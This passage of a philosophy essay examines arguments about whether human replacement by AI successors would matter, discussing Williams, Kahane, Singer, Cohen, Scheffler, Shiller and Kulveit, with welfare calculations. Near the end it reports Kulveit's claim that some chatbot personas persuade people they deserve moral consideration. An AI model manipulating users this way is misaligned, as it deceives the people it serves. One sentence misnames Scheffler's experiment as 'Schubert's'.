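Williams calls the idea of absolute importance "a relic of a world not yet thoroughly disenchanted", meaning a world in which God, or nature itself, was watching. Without that idea, human activities can be important or unimportant only from the human point of view. From that point of view they plainly are important, and Williams defends caring about humans as a form of loyalty. He admits that pointing out the confusion will seldom cure anyone's sense of insignificance, since the feeling probably has causes that argument doesn't affect.

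If Williams is right, the conclusion of the decentering argument doesn't follow, because the argument depends on humans having little worth to the universe. But he doesn't think they have great worth to it either, so he cannot say that human extinction would be a loss to the universe. He approves of Nietzsche's fable, in which the clever animals die out and it is as though nothing had happened.

### Kahane on what else has value

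Kahane thinks Williams confuses where value comes from with how widely one is looking. Williams treats cosmic significance as a kind of objective value, meaning value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and he thinks science leaves no room for such value. Kahane answers that the size of the universe is irrelevant, because if science ruled out objective value, it would do so even in a universe "the size of a matchbox".

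The cosmic question also doesn't require objective value. Someone who believes that all value comes from human attitudes can still say that the agony of a dying prehistoric mammal was bad, although no human existed at the time. If our attitudes can apply to events millions of years ago, they can presumably apply to events millions of light-years away. So Kahane gives cosmic significance a more ordinary meaning, which is how much attention something deserves when one considers everything, everywhere. He calls this "a view of *everywhere*" and warns against imagining it as a view from very far away. Someone in a distant galaxy would find it hard to see human suffering, but anyone who took account of everything would have to include it.

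Significance, in this sense, is different from value. A stain on someone's suit is a small misfortune, and it is just as bad after they witness a terrible accident, but it no longer deserves any attention. Widening the view has a similar effect. A tragedy that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and nothing at all in the annals of England. Kahane thinks a vast universe makes people feel unimportant because they keep widening the view and expect humanity to disappear from it, as the tragedy did.

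A local tragedy can disappear from the history of Oxfordshire because so much else has happened there. It would get a chapter if the rest of the county had always been empty. Most of the universe is empty, and as far as anyone knows, nothing beyond Earth can suffer or enjoy anything. A star exploding over lifeless planets therefore gives us no reason to pay less attention to humans.

Kahane gives no formula, but a simple fraction shows how his argument works. Let *v* be the value of humanity and *W* the value of everything else that exists. Humanity's share of the total is then

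*v*/(*v* + *W*)

Empty space adds nothing to *W*, however much there is. If only we have value, our share is 1. If the only other things of value are *N* civilisations as valuable as ours, our share is 1/(*N* + 1). Distance does not affect this fraction, so astronomy can change the answer only by finding someone else or by giving us better reason to think that nobody is there. Kahane concludes that if we are alone, we have "*immense* cosmic significance", and that we do not yet know whether we are.

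Kahane also has to account for what other animals and landscapes might contribute to *W*. Other animals certainly have some value, so humans stand out only if their intelligence gives them a distinctive or greater kind of value. Kahane thinks nearly everyone accepts that it does, though he notes that a few people deny it. If the Grand Canyon has value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it, so do trillions of canyons on planets nobody will ever visit, and together they might outweigh humanity. Kahane finds it absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of all the canyons. He thinks canyons either matter only to those who can contemplate them or matter far less than any thinking, feeling being.

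A perfect God would reduce the human share of total value more than the canyons would. God's value would be infinite, so the human share would be zero, even if the Sun went round the Earth. Kahane therefore thinks that people who blame their insignificance on the decline of religion have things backwards, because humans could be the most important thing in the universe only if God does not exist. Williams describes a different religious view, in which humans matter absolutely because God cares what happens to them, so they do not need a large share of the total value.

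The fraction also shows a weakness in Kahane's position. He says that if many other civilisations exist, "it would make little difference whether we exist". But the death of every human would remove the same amount of intrinsic value, *v*, however many others there were, even though *v* would be a smaller share of the total. A hospital fire that kills forty patients is just as great a loss in a country with many hospitals as in a country with few, though it may get less news coverage. Kahane could reply that if other civilisations existed, we would also lose the extra value that comes from being rare, but nobody knows how large that extra value is. Anyone who thinks Thomas Wright is too cheerful about the end of a world has reason to doubt this part of Kahane's argument too.

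Kahane makes a concession in passing that matters more for human replacement. It is good that beings like us exist, he writes, but "it's not especially important that these beings would be *us humans*". He was thinking of other creatures that might have evolved in our place, and he adds that now that we are here, we are not at all easy to replace if life is rare. The article doesn't discuss AI. But if people built AI systems whose lives were as valuable as human lives, replacements would be available even if life is rare, and the total value in the universe might not fall when the last human died. Our being alone would make it terrible for all minds to disappear, but without some further reason it would not make it worse for other minds of equal value to replace human ones.

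### Lo Sapio's wager

Besides arguing from rarity, Lo Sapio offers a bet for people who are unsure whether human extinction would matter cosmically. He is responding to the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks people should stop having children and let humanity die out early. Benatar's main argument is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. On this view, someone who never exists avoids something bad and loses nothing. Lo Sapio replies that we don't know whether we have cosmic importance, and should take precautions in case we do. His table compares the outcomes from the human point of view and from that of eternity.

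| | Humans die out | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| Human point of view | Bad | Good |
| Point of view of eternity | Not good, maybe bad | Not bad, maybe good |

Survival does better in both rows, so Lo Sapio can recommend it without estimating any probabilities. That works only because the table leaves out the possibility that human survival is bad from the point of view of eternity, as it might be if humans spread factory farming through the galaxy. If survival could turn out badly, the bet depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be. Blaise Pascal's own wager, that it is prudent to believe in God because the reward would be infinite, has the same problem, since there might be a God who punishes people for believing out of prudence. Benatar would also reject the "good" in the top row, because he thinks most lives contain more suffering than people admit.

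The table has no column for a future in which humans die out and AI continues. Lo Sapio thinks extinction would be a cosmic loss because humans are the only beings known to create or appreciate values, so values would disappear with them. AI successors who valued things would prevent that loss. His premise that values are "part of the fabric of the universe" doesn't count against replacement by such successors either. If values are part of the universe as gravity is, it is unclear why they would vanish when humans do.

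He then argues that the universe's point of view is the human one. If only one member of a group has a perspective, he reasons, the group's perspective must be that member's, and humans may be the only part of the universe that has one. But if only one passenger on a coach is awake and wants to stop for lunch, it doesn't follow that the passengers as a group want to stop. The claim would also undermine the wager, because if the point of view of eternity is only the human one, the two rows of the table are identical and the wager adds nothing to the fact that humans would rather survive.

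### With or without a cosmic standpoint

Anyone who concludes from astronomy that humans are unimportant has to say whether there is a cosmic standpoint from which to judge this. If there is none, as Williams believes, then humans can't be unimportant from it, and astronomy hasn't changed people's reasons for caring about human survival. If there is one, as Kahane believes, then humans' importance depends on how much value they have and on what else has value, not on where they are in the universe.

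Appealing to God's standpoint doesn't show that our place in the universe settles what we are worth, because the answer would then depend on what God cares about. A God who cared about humans could do so wherever they lived. In Galileo's *Dialogue*, Salviati illustrates this with the sun, which ripens a single grape as fully as if it had nothing else to do.

Successionists could still argue from Kahane's standpoint that AI successors would have lives at least as valuable as ours, and that nothing else should count. To support the first claim, they would need to know whether the machines can feel anything and, if so, what their lives would be like, and the Sun's position in the Milky Way doesn't help answer either question.

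## Whether attachment to humanity is a prejudice

Some people want humans to continue to exist even though they don't believe humans are central, large or rare. The second version of step 3 applies even to them, because it treats the attachment itself as a kind of self-centredness. The reasoning is that humans have flattered themselves many times in the past, so a feeling that favours humans deserves suspicion.

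This is a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by explaining what caused it. In a 2011 paper on evolution and ethics, Guy Kahane set out the usual form. Its premises are that a certain process produced the belief and that this process doesn't track the truth, and it concludes that the belief is unjustified. If an estate agent tells every client that their house is worth a million pounds, a client who believed the figure should stop relying on it, although the house may still be worth that much.

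Let *W* be the claim that human continuity is worth wanting for its own sake, and *A* the fact that people feel attached to it. The feeling changes the odds of *W* like this:

P(*W* | *A*)/P(not *W* | *A*) = P(*W*)/P(not *W*) × P(*A* | *W*)/P(*A* | not *W*)

If self-love would make people feel attached whether or not *W* is true, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A successful debunking argument therefore removes one piece of support for human continuity but adds nothing to the case for indifference. Freud, whose explanation of human vanity this argument borrows, made a similar point about religion in 1927. He called a belief an illusion if a wish had produced it, but added that illusions need not be false, since a girl who imagines that a prince will marry her is occasionally right.

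Attachments are also harder to debunk than beliefs. Parents love their children partly because ancestors who neglected theirs left fewer descendants, and hardly anyone who learns this loves their children less. An attachment can be debunked when it rests on a false belief, as when a man is devoted to a friend because he wrongly thinks the friend once saved his life. So the debunker has to show that people want humans to continue because they believe humans are superior, and that they would stop wanting this if they gave up the belief. Jeremy Lent is a counterexample, because he rejects human supremacy but still wants there to be future generations.

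Bernard Williams had a test for such cases, which *The Human Prejudice* mentions in a footnote and his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) explains. The test is roughly whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, in the same book he explained without appealing to God or Plato's Forms how people could have come to value truthfulness, and he hoped that this understanding would help to sustain the value.

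### Singer's case against speciesism

A critic can argue, without appealing to the history of science, that favouring humans is arbitrary, whatever its cause. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made this argument famous as the charge of speciesism. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer describes his alternative as equal consideration of interests, under which similar interests count equally, whoever has them.

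Singer starts from equality among humans. People differ in strength, intelligence and kindness, so if equality depended on equal abilities, people would not be equal. In a passage that Bonnie Steinbock quotes in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, he says that equality is instead "a prescription of how we should treat humans". A clever person's toothache doesn't count for more than a dull person's. If cleverness makes no difference between two people, it is hard to see why it should make a difference between a human and a pig. Anyone who insists that it does has to explain how newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities should count, since some of them can reason no better than a pig.

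Equal consideration allows for different treatment. Singer thinks it is usually more serious to kill a person than to kill a mouse, because a person is aware of herself as a being with a past and a future. He calls any being with this awareness a person, so a machine could in principle be one.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan found Singer's charge compelling for years and then changed his mind. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) argues that Singer hasn't shown speciesism to be mere prejudice, and that most people aren't speciesists. He thinks they hold what he calls modal personism, which gives extra weight to persons and to those who could have been persons. This explains why a baby born with severe brain damage seems to matter more than a pig. But it doesn't support preferring humans to AI successors, because the successors might be persons too.

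Singer's principle is a rule for weighing the interests of beings that have them. It offers less guidance about a future in which the last humans die contented and childless and AI carries on. Someone who wishes those humans had had children isn't discounting anyone's interests, unless the children would have taken something from the machines.

Still, a wish can be objectionable even when it has no immediate victim. White nationalists often say they only want white people to go on existing, and few others find this innocent. Someone who wants humans to go on existing therefore has to explain how that wish is different.

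### Williams on what racists say

According to Williams, people who favour humans need only mean that humans matter more *to us*, and they don't have to assume a cosmic scale of importance. He also considers the objection that "she's one of us" is no more a reason to favour someone than "he's white".

He answers it by looking at how racists and sexists have defended themselves. Few of them thought that "he's white" was a reason. They discriminated without giving a reason, and when someone demanded one, they said that black people or women were weaker in intellect or morals. Those claims were at least relevant to who should get a job or a vote, but they were false, and people believed them because they supported the system of discrimination, so the claims would do badly on Williams's test.

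"It's a human being" works differently. When rescuers hear that people are trapped in a burning building, they send everything they have without asking whether those people can reason. Williams doubts that there is a further justification for this. He can't see how human language, literature and technology would justify eating other animals or spraying insects, and he finds the variety of insects at least as amazing as those achievements.

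If he is right, the attachment doesn't rest on a belief in human superiority, so the debunking argument lacks the premise it needs. He admits that the attachment could still be a prejudice. A critic could say the prejudice goes so deep that people can't even produce bad reasons for it.

In his online teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger makes two good objections to Williams. He doubts that rescuers would make the same effort for someone in a permanent vegetative state. If they wouldn't, they care about more than species. He also asks why Williams thinks critics of speciesism need a cosmic point of view. A human who says humans are no more important than other animals is speaking from a human point of view as much as Williams is.

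Williams would agree that people can value reason or sentience from a human point of view. He objects that they also value humanity from that point of view, and that nothing gives either value more authority than the other. This makes his position as well supported as his critics', but not better supported.

Williams also attacks the imaginary observer that utilitarians use to correct for bias, who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. He thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu both replied that this follows only if the observer ignores happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by comparing the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. Grau suspects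 that no sane being could take on so much pain and find much consolation in the pleasures.

Singer's argument is stronger than Williams's here. A judge can give equal weight to two victims' injuries without feeling their pain, and the same is true of impartiality toward a billion victims. Williams is more convincing when he says that people could not stay sane if they cared about all suffering equally. That shows that some partiality is unavoidable, but people could be partial to their families and indifferent to their species.

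### The aliens and the question of sides

Williams says that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't argue back. A white man who thought this was the only question about women or black people would already be prejudiced. Williams then imagines a harder case, the arrival of aliens who can argue.

If aliens wanted to eat us, we would defend ourselves, and the question of their rights would not arise. But they might be kind and also disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and want to live very close to us. Or they might be pleasant to look at, fair-minded, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. Long experience would have taught them that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they would painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities.

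Williams expects that some humans would collaborate and others would resist, perhaps under the slogan "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks everyone already has this idea and uses it whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely need to name it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species in reply.

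Finally, Williams supposes these wise aliens study human history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. People who believe morality consists of principles any rational being could share might have to agree. If they felt reluctant, they couldn't rule out that their reluctance was one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

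Singer answered in 2009, in a reply that Grau quotes: "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove us. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, he would accept it and reject the instinct to side with his own species.

Savulescu thinks people could resist out of self-interest, which sometimes gives them more reason to act than morality does. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether a universal morality would *permit* resistance. Elsewhere in the same essay, Savulescu goes further and writes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". That comes close to approving of replacement, but it is not indifference, because it depends on the successors being superior.

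Asking people which side they are on doesn't settle who is right. Slaveholders in the American South could have asked a white neighbour who opposed slavery the same question, and he would have been right to side against them. Williams knew that appeals to group loyalty often come with lies and violence. But his story does show that anyone who treats attachment to humanity as a mere bias must be ready to agree to removing everyone if the argument for it is good enough.

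Williams's story about aliens fits AI better than it fits animals, because AI systems can already argue. But the aliens in the story arrive uninvited. People decide whether to build AI successors, so people can ask which side they are on before those successors exist.

### Species, race and the family

Jeff McMahan, a vegetarian, was Williams's doctoral student for seven years. He was too intimidated to ask Williams how he justified eating meat, so he assumed that Williams had good arguments. After Williams died, a friend sent McMahan the text of the lecture, and he found it "a profound disappointment". He makes two objections to it in *Bernard Williams*, his memoir of Williams.

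One argument is that special relations strengthen our reasons to help but do not weaken our reasons not to harm. A father has more reason to save his own child than a stranger's, but that doesn't make it more permissible for him to kill the stranger's child. So even if belonging to the same species is a special relation, it can't excuse the harm people do to animals. This argument is persuasive, and it would apply equally to machines that could suffer. But it does little to undermine the wish for human continuity, since a person can want humans to have descendants without wanting to hurt anything.

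The other objection is more serious here. Relations differ in strength, and McMahan places sharing a species near sharing a race, at the opposite end from the relation between parent and child. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) explains that belonging to the same species is a matter of ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, and he doesn't see how a purely biological relation could matter in itself. He contrasts it with belonging to the same culture, which consists partly of shared values. He adds that a special relation gives reasons only to those who stand in it. If people's only reason to favour humans is that they are human themselves, a Martian would have no such reason, and neither would an AI.

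Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably be astonished and then treat them as before, so he concludes that species was never what we cared about.

Grau replies that we should use the ordinary idea of a human being, the kind of creature we are and live among, rather than the biologist's idea of a species. People had the ordinary idea long before they knew about genes. The silicon neighbours would be human beings in that sense.

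This reply defends attachment to humanity against the charge that it is about chemistry. But if silicon neighbours can be human, then an AI that had grown up in human society might be too, and a future full of such beings might not count as human replacement. Grau doesn't say how much shared life would be enough to make an AI human.

The same difficulty affects an argument in the Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice*. If a white racist's family woke up with brown skin, he would hardly think this a good reason to treat them differently. Most people whose families woke up as cockroaches, with cockroach minds, would think it a very good reason. The article concludes that species matters to us in a way that skin colour doesn't. But in the cockroach example, the family's minds change along with their species. If the family woke up in metal bodies with their memories and personalities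 intact, most people would presumably still treat them as family.

Grau draws on the work of Cora Diamond, who argued in 1978 that theories like Singer's overlook much of what being human means to us. We don't eat our dead, for example, although a corpse has no interests and can't reason. In 2018 she defended Williams's lecture, arguing that Singer and McMahan had misunderstood it and that it belongs with his wider criticism of moral theories. The lecture supports her on at least one point. McMahan reads it as a defence of meat-eating, but Williams objects to the framework used by opponents of speciesism while granting that they quite often have a point about how people treat animals.

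In *Humanism* (2019), Kieran Setiya makes a bolder claim than Williams. He argues that being human is ethically relevant and gives us reasons to care about other humans that don't apply to other animals. These reasons also apply to people born with severe cognitive disabilities, who on his view have the same worth as anyone else.

In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (written in 2025, published in 2026), Fiorella Battaglia questions whether "the human" can serve as a moral reason, because people appeal to humanity both to justify what they do and to expose injustice. She concludes that the inconsistency is only apparent. Using a reason in both directions can make it look unreliable, but ordinary moral reasons are used this way too. "He's your son" explains why a man pays one boy's school fees, and also why he would be wrong to refuse.

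Her more lasting complaint is that putting humans at the moral centre may give people a reason to care for the rest of nature without motivating them to do so. She illustrates this with Kant, who thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it damages the cruel person's character. She is criticising the view that only human interests matter in themselves, which neither Williams nor Grau holds.

### Keeping what is already here

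In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. If a museum could destroy a good painting and get a slightly better one in exchange, Cohen thought it should usually keep the painting it has. A person who would make the swap cares about the amount of value in the museum but doesn't value the painting.

Suppose that an existing thing has value *v* and its replacement would have value *w*. Someone who wants as much value as possible makes the exchange whenever *w* > *v*, and doesn't care either way when they are equal. Cohen's conservative makes it only when

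*w* > *v* + *k*

where *k* is some positive amount. Cohen gave no figure and would have disliked the idea of calculating one. He did accept that a large enough improvement could justify a loss. In these terms, indifference to human replacement is the view that *k* is zero, and a conservative would prefer to keep humanity even if AI successors would be just as good.

Someone can hold this preference without claiming that humans are better than anything else, and can keep it even if the successors would be somewhat better. But the preference does require humanity to be something that can be preserved. Everyone alive now will die in any case, so the argument has to treat humanity as something that lasts while its members change, as a college or an orchestra does.

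Cohen distinguished valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it for its connection with oneself. His example of the second was an eraser that he had used since he became a lecturer and would not have exchanged for a new one. People can value humanity in both ways, because it may be worth keeping regardless of who is judging and because it is their own.

Cohen's argument doesn't justify a racist's attachment to the white race. The bias Cohen defends protects only things that have value, and he said explicitly that it doesn't protect injustice. People drew the boundaries of the white race largely to decide whom they could enslave or exclude, and what is valuable about white people is also valuable about everyone else. The argument applies better to a language or a musical tradition. Wanting Basque to survive isn't racist, although using that as a reason to keep other people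 out of jobs would be.

On Cohen's view, the bias would also protect AI successors if they came to exist and had valuable lives. Defenders of humanity may not like this.

### Needing people to come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would still be deeply upset, and that much of what they do would seem less worth doing. Cancer researchers, for example, might see little point in continuing their research.

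To separate this effect from grief for people who would die early, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more people are born. Scheffler thinks the effect would be much the same. He concludes that in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we already know that we will die and we carry on with our lives anyway.

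People who respond as Samuel Scheffler expects have joined projects that began before them, and they want somebody to carry those projects on. They aren't claiming to be superior. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler adds that people may care about the future out of love for humanity.

Like the infertility version of Schubert's experiment, this story leaves out AI. How much of the loss AI successors could make up for depends on a person's projects. A physicist might be satisfied if they went on doing physics. But they would have no use for a cure for cancer, and a woman who hoped her granddaughter would one day sing the songs she taught her might not be content with an accurate recording. Scheffler's prediction is also a conjecture about how people would react, supported by imagined cases rather than experiments.

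The comparison with racism is more awkward for Scheffler than for Cohen. A white nationalist may sincerely feel that his life would be pointless if his grandchildren were not white, but having that need doesn't make it respectable. Scheffler can answer that such needs give people good reasons only when what they care about is worth caring about, and that racial purity isn't. But this answer depends on a judgement about value that the thought experiment doesn't provide.

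### Humanity as valuable for its own sake

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for the good it does to individuals. The right response to something with final value is often to preserve it. This gives a reason to prevent extinction other than the familiar one, which is that it would allow more happy lives. Many people doubt the familiar reason because they think there is nothing wrong with declining to have a child who would have been happy. Frick's reason doesn't require as many humans as possible, just as someone who loves tigers need not want them in every forest.

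Frick's argument doesn't require humans to be superior either, because something can have final value even if other things have as much or more. His argument also doesn't support racism, provided that humanity is valuable for things like thought, morality and art, which aren't exclusive to any race.

AI successors might have all of those things, however. The better shared human capacities explain why race doesn't matter, the weaker the grounds they give for objecting to replacement by machines that also have them. Preferring humans because humanity is *ours* avoids this problem, but anyone who defends that preference has to explain why "ours" is an acceptable reason here and not when a racist gives it.

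The most promising answer appeals to both humanity's capacities and our shared history. The capacities explain why humanity is worth being attached to, and the history explains why we are attached to it rather than to some equally good alternative. Similarly, many people would make good friends, but it isn't prejudice to be loyal to the friends you have. Racial loyalty to white people lacks the first kind of justification, because whiteness isn't what makes anyone worth caring about, and racists usually treat outsiders unjustly as well.

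This defence shows that attachment to humanity is permissible, but not that everyone must share it. A person who feels no loyalty to humanity has not made a mistake in reasoning.

### Debunking the successionists

Defenders of humanity can use debunking arguments too. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why it might spread. He argues that it relieves several tensions. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, but nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Becoming obsolete is sad to think about, and catastrophe is frightening. People also dislike being on the wrong side of history, and two or three centuries of experience have taught them that new technology usually makes life better.

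Successionism deals with all of these at once. If machines are our rightful heirs, then the people who build them are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks the belief forms from ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for humans as "dumb apes" or the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children". He also thinks AI systems may themselves spread milder versions of it, because some chatbot personas succeed by persuading people that the personas deserve moral consideration.

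As an argument against successionism, this has the same weakness as the argument from human vanity, because a comforting belief can still be true. Kulveit gives his reasons for rejecting successionism separately, in an appendix. He argues there, among other things, that successionists often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the kind of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents it.

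Kulveit's explanation also needs evidence that he doesn't provide. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people had reason to feel guilty about building dangerous AI. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not who thought of it. That explanation could be tested, because he claims the tension is stronger in people closer to the development of advanced AI. Researchers could ask people about replacement before they join an AI company and again two years later, and compare them with equally well-informed people who work elsewhere. If working at an AI company made no difference to their views, guilt would be a poor explanation.

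The other side is just as easy to debunk. Evolution gave people a strong interest in their descendants, and the thought that humanity will go on comforts anyone afraid of dying. It is also flattering to believe that one has seen a danger others have missed. If explanations like these were enough to discredit a view, they would discredit both, and people would have to return to assessing the arguments.

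Successionism is a claim that human replacement would be acceptable or good, so it matters whether its supporters were likely to believe it whether or not it was true. But people can be attached to humanity and want it to continue without making any such claim, which leaves less for a debunking argument to challenge. If they argue that everyone else ought to want the same thing, they are making a claim that is open to the same challenge.

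Kulveit advises readers to pause when they find an elegant way out of their worries about AI, especially one that makes them feel enlightened or heroic. This advice probably also applies to the resisters in Williams's story, who march under their banner to defend humanity and may feel heroic doing so.

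## What a case for indifference to replacement would need instead

One can argue for human replacement without mentioning Copernicus or the size of the universe. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), argues from two assumptions about technology and a principle about future generations. It concludes that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and make better use of resources, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and let the creatures have the resources we would have used.

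Shiller's proposal for replacing humanity rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but he doesn't say that refusing would be wrong, and he accepts that people may have a right to natural children.

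### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. They could be conscious, fall in love and write novels full of self-doubt. His main support is that artificial devices increasingly do the work of neurons. If neurons control what we do, then enough artificial ones, correctly arranged, would make a creature that behaves as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it also feels as we do. This argument is reasonable for a copy of a brain but weaker for a system that learned to talk from human writing, which would describe pain well whether or not it felt any. Shiller calls doubt about artificial consciousness "a very reasonable stance", but thinks it is risky for people who dislike his conclusion to rely on it, since later research might remove the doubt.

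He also assumes that artificial creatures could lack our worst traits. Evolution shaped humans for survival, not well-being, so we age, want things we can't have, and are cruel to one another. A designer could leave all that out, but designers face pressures too. A company that trains AI systems selects for what customers will pay for, and there is no obvious reason to expect that to produce happy lives more reliably than natural selection did.

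The moral premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause matters because large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. If we go on burning coal, the people who suffer for it in 2200 can't complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed if we had stopped. Most people still think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. So we seem to have reasons to care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

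Shiller then asks why anyone who accepts this should deny that we ought to make a small sacrifice to make the future much better. We can distinguish harming a neighbour from failing to help him, but that distinction is hard to apply to people whose existence depends on our choice, because there is no level of well-being they would have had anyway. Shiller adds that nearly every large policy does some damage in the long run, so we could hardly do anything if only the damage counted.

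This is a good argument for doing more for our descendants. It supports replacement only if replacement comes at "low cost" to the living. If Scheffler is right about how people would react to universal infertility, the living could lose a great deal, since much of what they do would come to seem pointless. Shiller expects the company of artificial progeny to prevent such despair. He may be right, but nobody has yet been able to test this.

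Shiller draws a parallel with Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller thinks this principle implies that we should choose an artificial child over a natural one if the artificial child would have a better life. But Savulescu was writing about couples choosing among their own possible children. Few people would tell a couple to stay childless and pay for a happier family nearby to have a third baby. Shiller therefore needs artificial creatures to count as our children, and he says that being made of silicon is morally irrelevant to whether they do.

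Shiller's replies to objections are mostly effective. One objection is that imperfection gives life depth. He answers that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial people mortality, or even gambling problems, if these improved their lives. Another objection is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He answers that building a good design is easier than repairing an old one, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of farmland.

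One objection to Shiller's argument is that perhaps we should preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as we preserve gorillas and blue whales. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than people are, but he also allows that we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities. This seems to concede more than he notices, because humanity would then continue. If humans kept one per cent of the Earth's resources, the successors' total welfare would presumably be about one per cent lower than it could have been. So even if every premise of the argument from scarce resources is true, the argument supports a future with few humans and gives only a weak reason for having none.

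### When only the amount of good counts

Shiller approves of replacement because the successors would have better lives, so his thesis doesn't apply if their lives would be only as good as ours. Behind it, though, is his belief that no "weighty justification" exists for preferring humans as such, and that is indifference. The usual support for this belief is an impersonal view of value, on which an outcome is better if it contains more good and it makes no difference who has the good. In the simplest version, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare:

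*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Replacing one individual with another who has the same welfare does not change *V*. Many philosophers prefer a person-affecting view, on which one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for some particular individual. On this view, never existing is not bad for anyone.

Suppose the future will contain either 10 billion humans or, after a handover, 10 billion successors, and each life will be worth 100 units of welfare. Both futures contain 1 trillion units, so the impersonal view gives no reason to prefer either. The person-affecting view gives no reason either, but only because humans who are never born would lose nothing. It would still give none if the successors' lives were twice as good, or if nobody came after us.

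Suppose that 10 billion people are alive at the handover and that each of them loses 4 units, perhaps because they had wanted grandchildren. Both views now favour humans, but they differ on what could make up for the loss. On the impersonal view, it would be made up if each successor's life were worth 104 units. If the successors last for a thousand generations, an extra 0.004 units per life is enough, because the living lose only once while the gain recurs. Shiller says that the reasons for replacement grow stronger if the benefits keep accruing. On the person-affecting view, better lives for the successors could not make up for the loss to the living, so replacement would be favoured only if the living themselves gained by it, for example because the successors cured their diseases.

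If there is also a 50 per cent chance that the successors feel nothing, and a being without feelings has no welfare, the expected total for the successors is 460 billion, which is half of 1,000 billion, less the 40 billion that the living lose. Successors who do feel would each need a life worth 208 units to restore the tie. A long future no longer helps much, because the same doubt applies to every generation. After a thousand generations, the figure is still just over 200. Someone who dislikes gambling with the whole future will want more. If she ranks outcomes by the square root of total welfare, she will want lives worth 400 units before counting the losses of the living.

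On a person-affecting view, as long as nobody alive minded, replacing humans with 10 billion unfeeling machines would be as acceptable as replacing them with 10 billion happy ones. Many people will think this is a good reason to reject the view.

Some philosophers would assign some value to the unfeeling successors. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose AI successors as a fallback in case climate change or an incurable virus brings humans close to extinction, and they seem to allow that the successors might have no subjective experience. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, grants that knowledge, skill and achievement might have some value without experience. If these were worth 20 units to each unfeeling successor, the expected total would rise by 100 billion. But the commentary asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a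 sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we played the piano superbly. Probably few would, which suggests that the figure should be low.

The last addition is a value for humanity itself, of the kind Frick defends. If that value is 100 billion units, a tenth of the value of all the human lives in the example, the successors' lives must be worth 228 units each. Someone who thinks only welfare counts will leave this value out and keep the figure at 208.

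| Added at each step | Human future (billions of units) | Successors at 100 units each (billions) | What a feeling successor's life must be worth for a tie, on the impersonal view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Living people lose 4 units each | 1,000 | 960 | 104 | Prefers humans |
| Even chance that successors feel nothing | 1,000 | 460 | 208 | Prefers humans |
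| A value for humanity itself | 1,100 | 460 | 228, or 208 if only welfare counts | Prefers humans |

The value for humanity matters most where everything else is equal. In the first row of the table, any positive amount of it turns indifference into a preference for humans. Partiality and Cohen's bias towards what already exists have the same effect. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to go further by saying that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value", but they say humans have it as "sentient, conscious and rational entities", which AI successors might also be.

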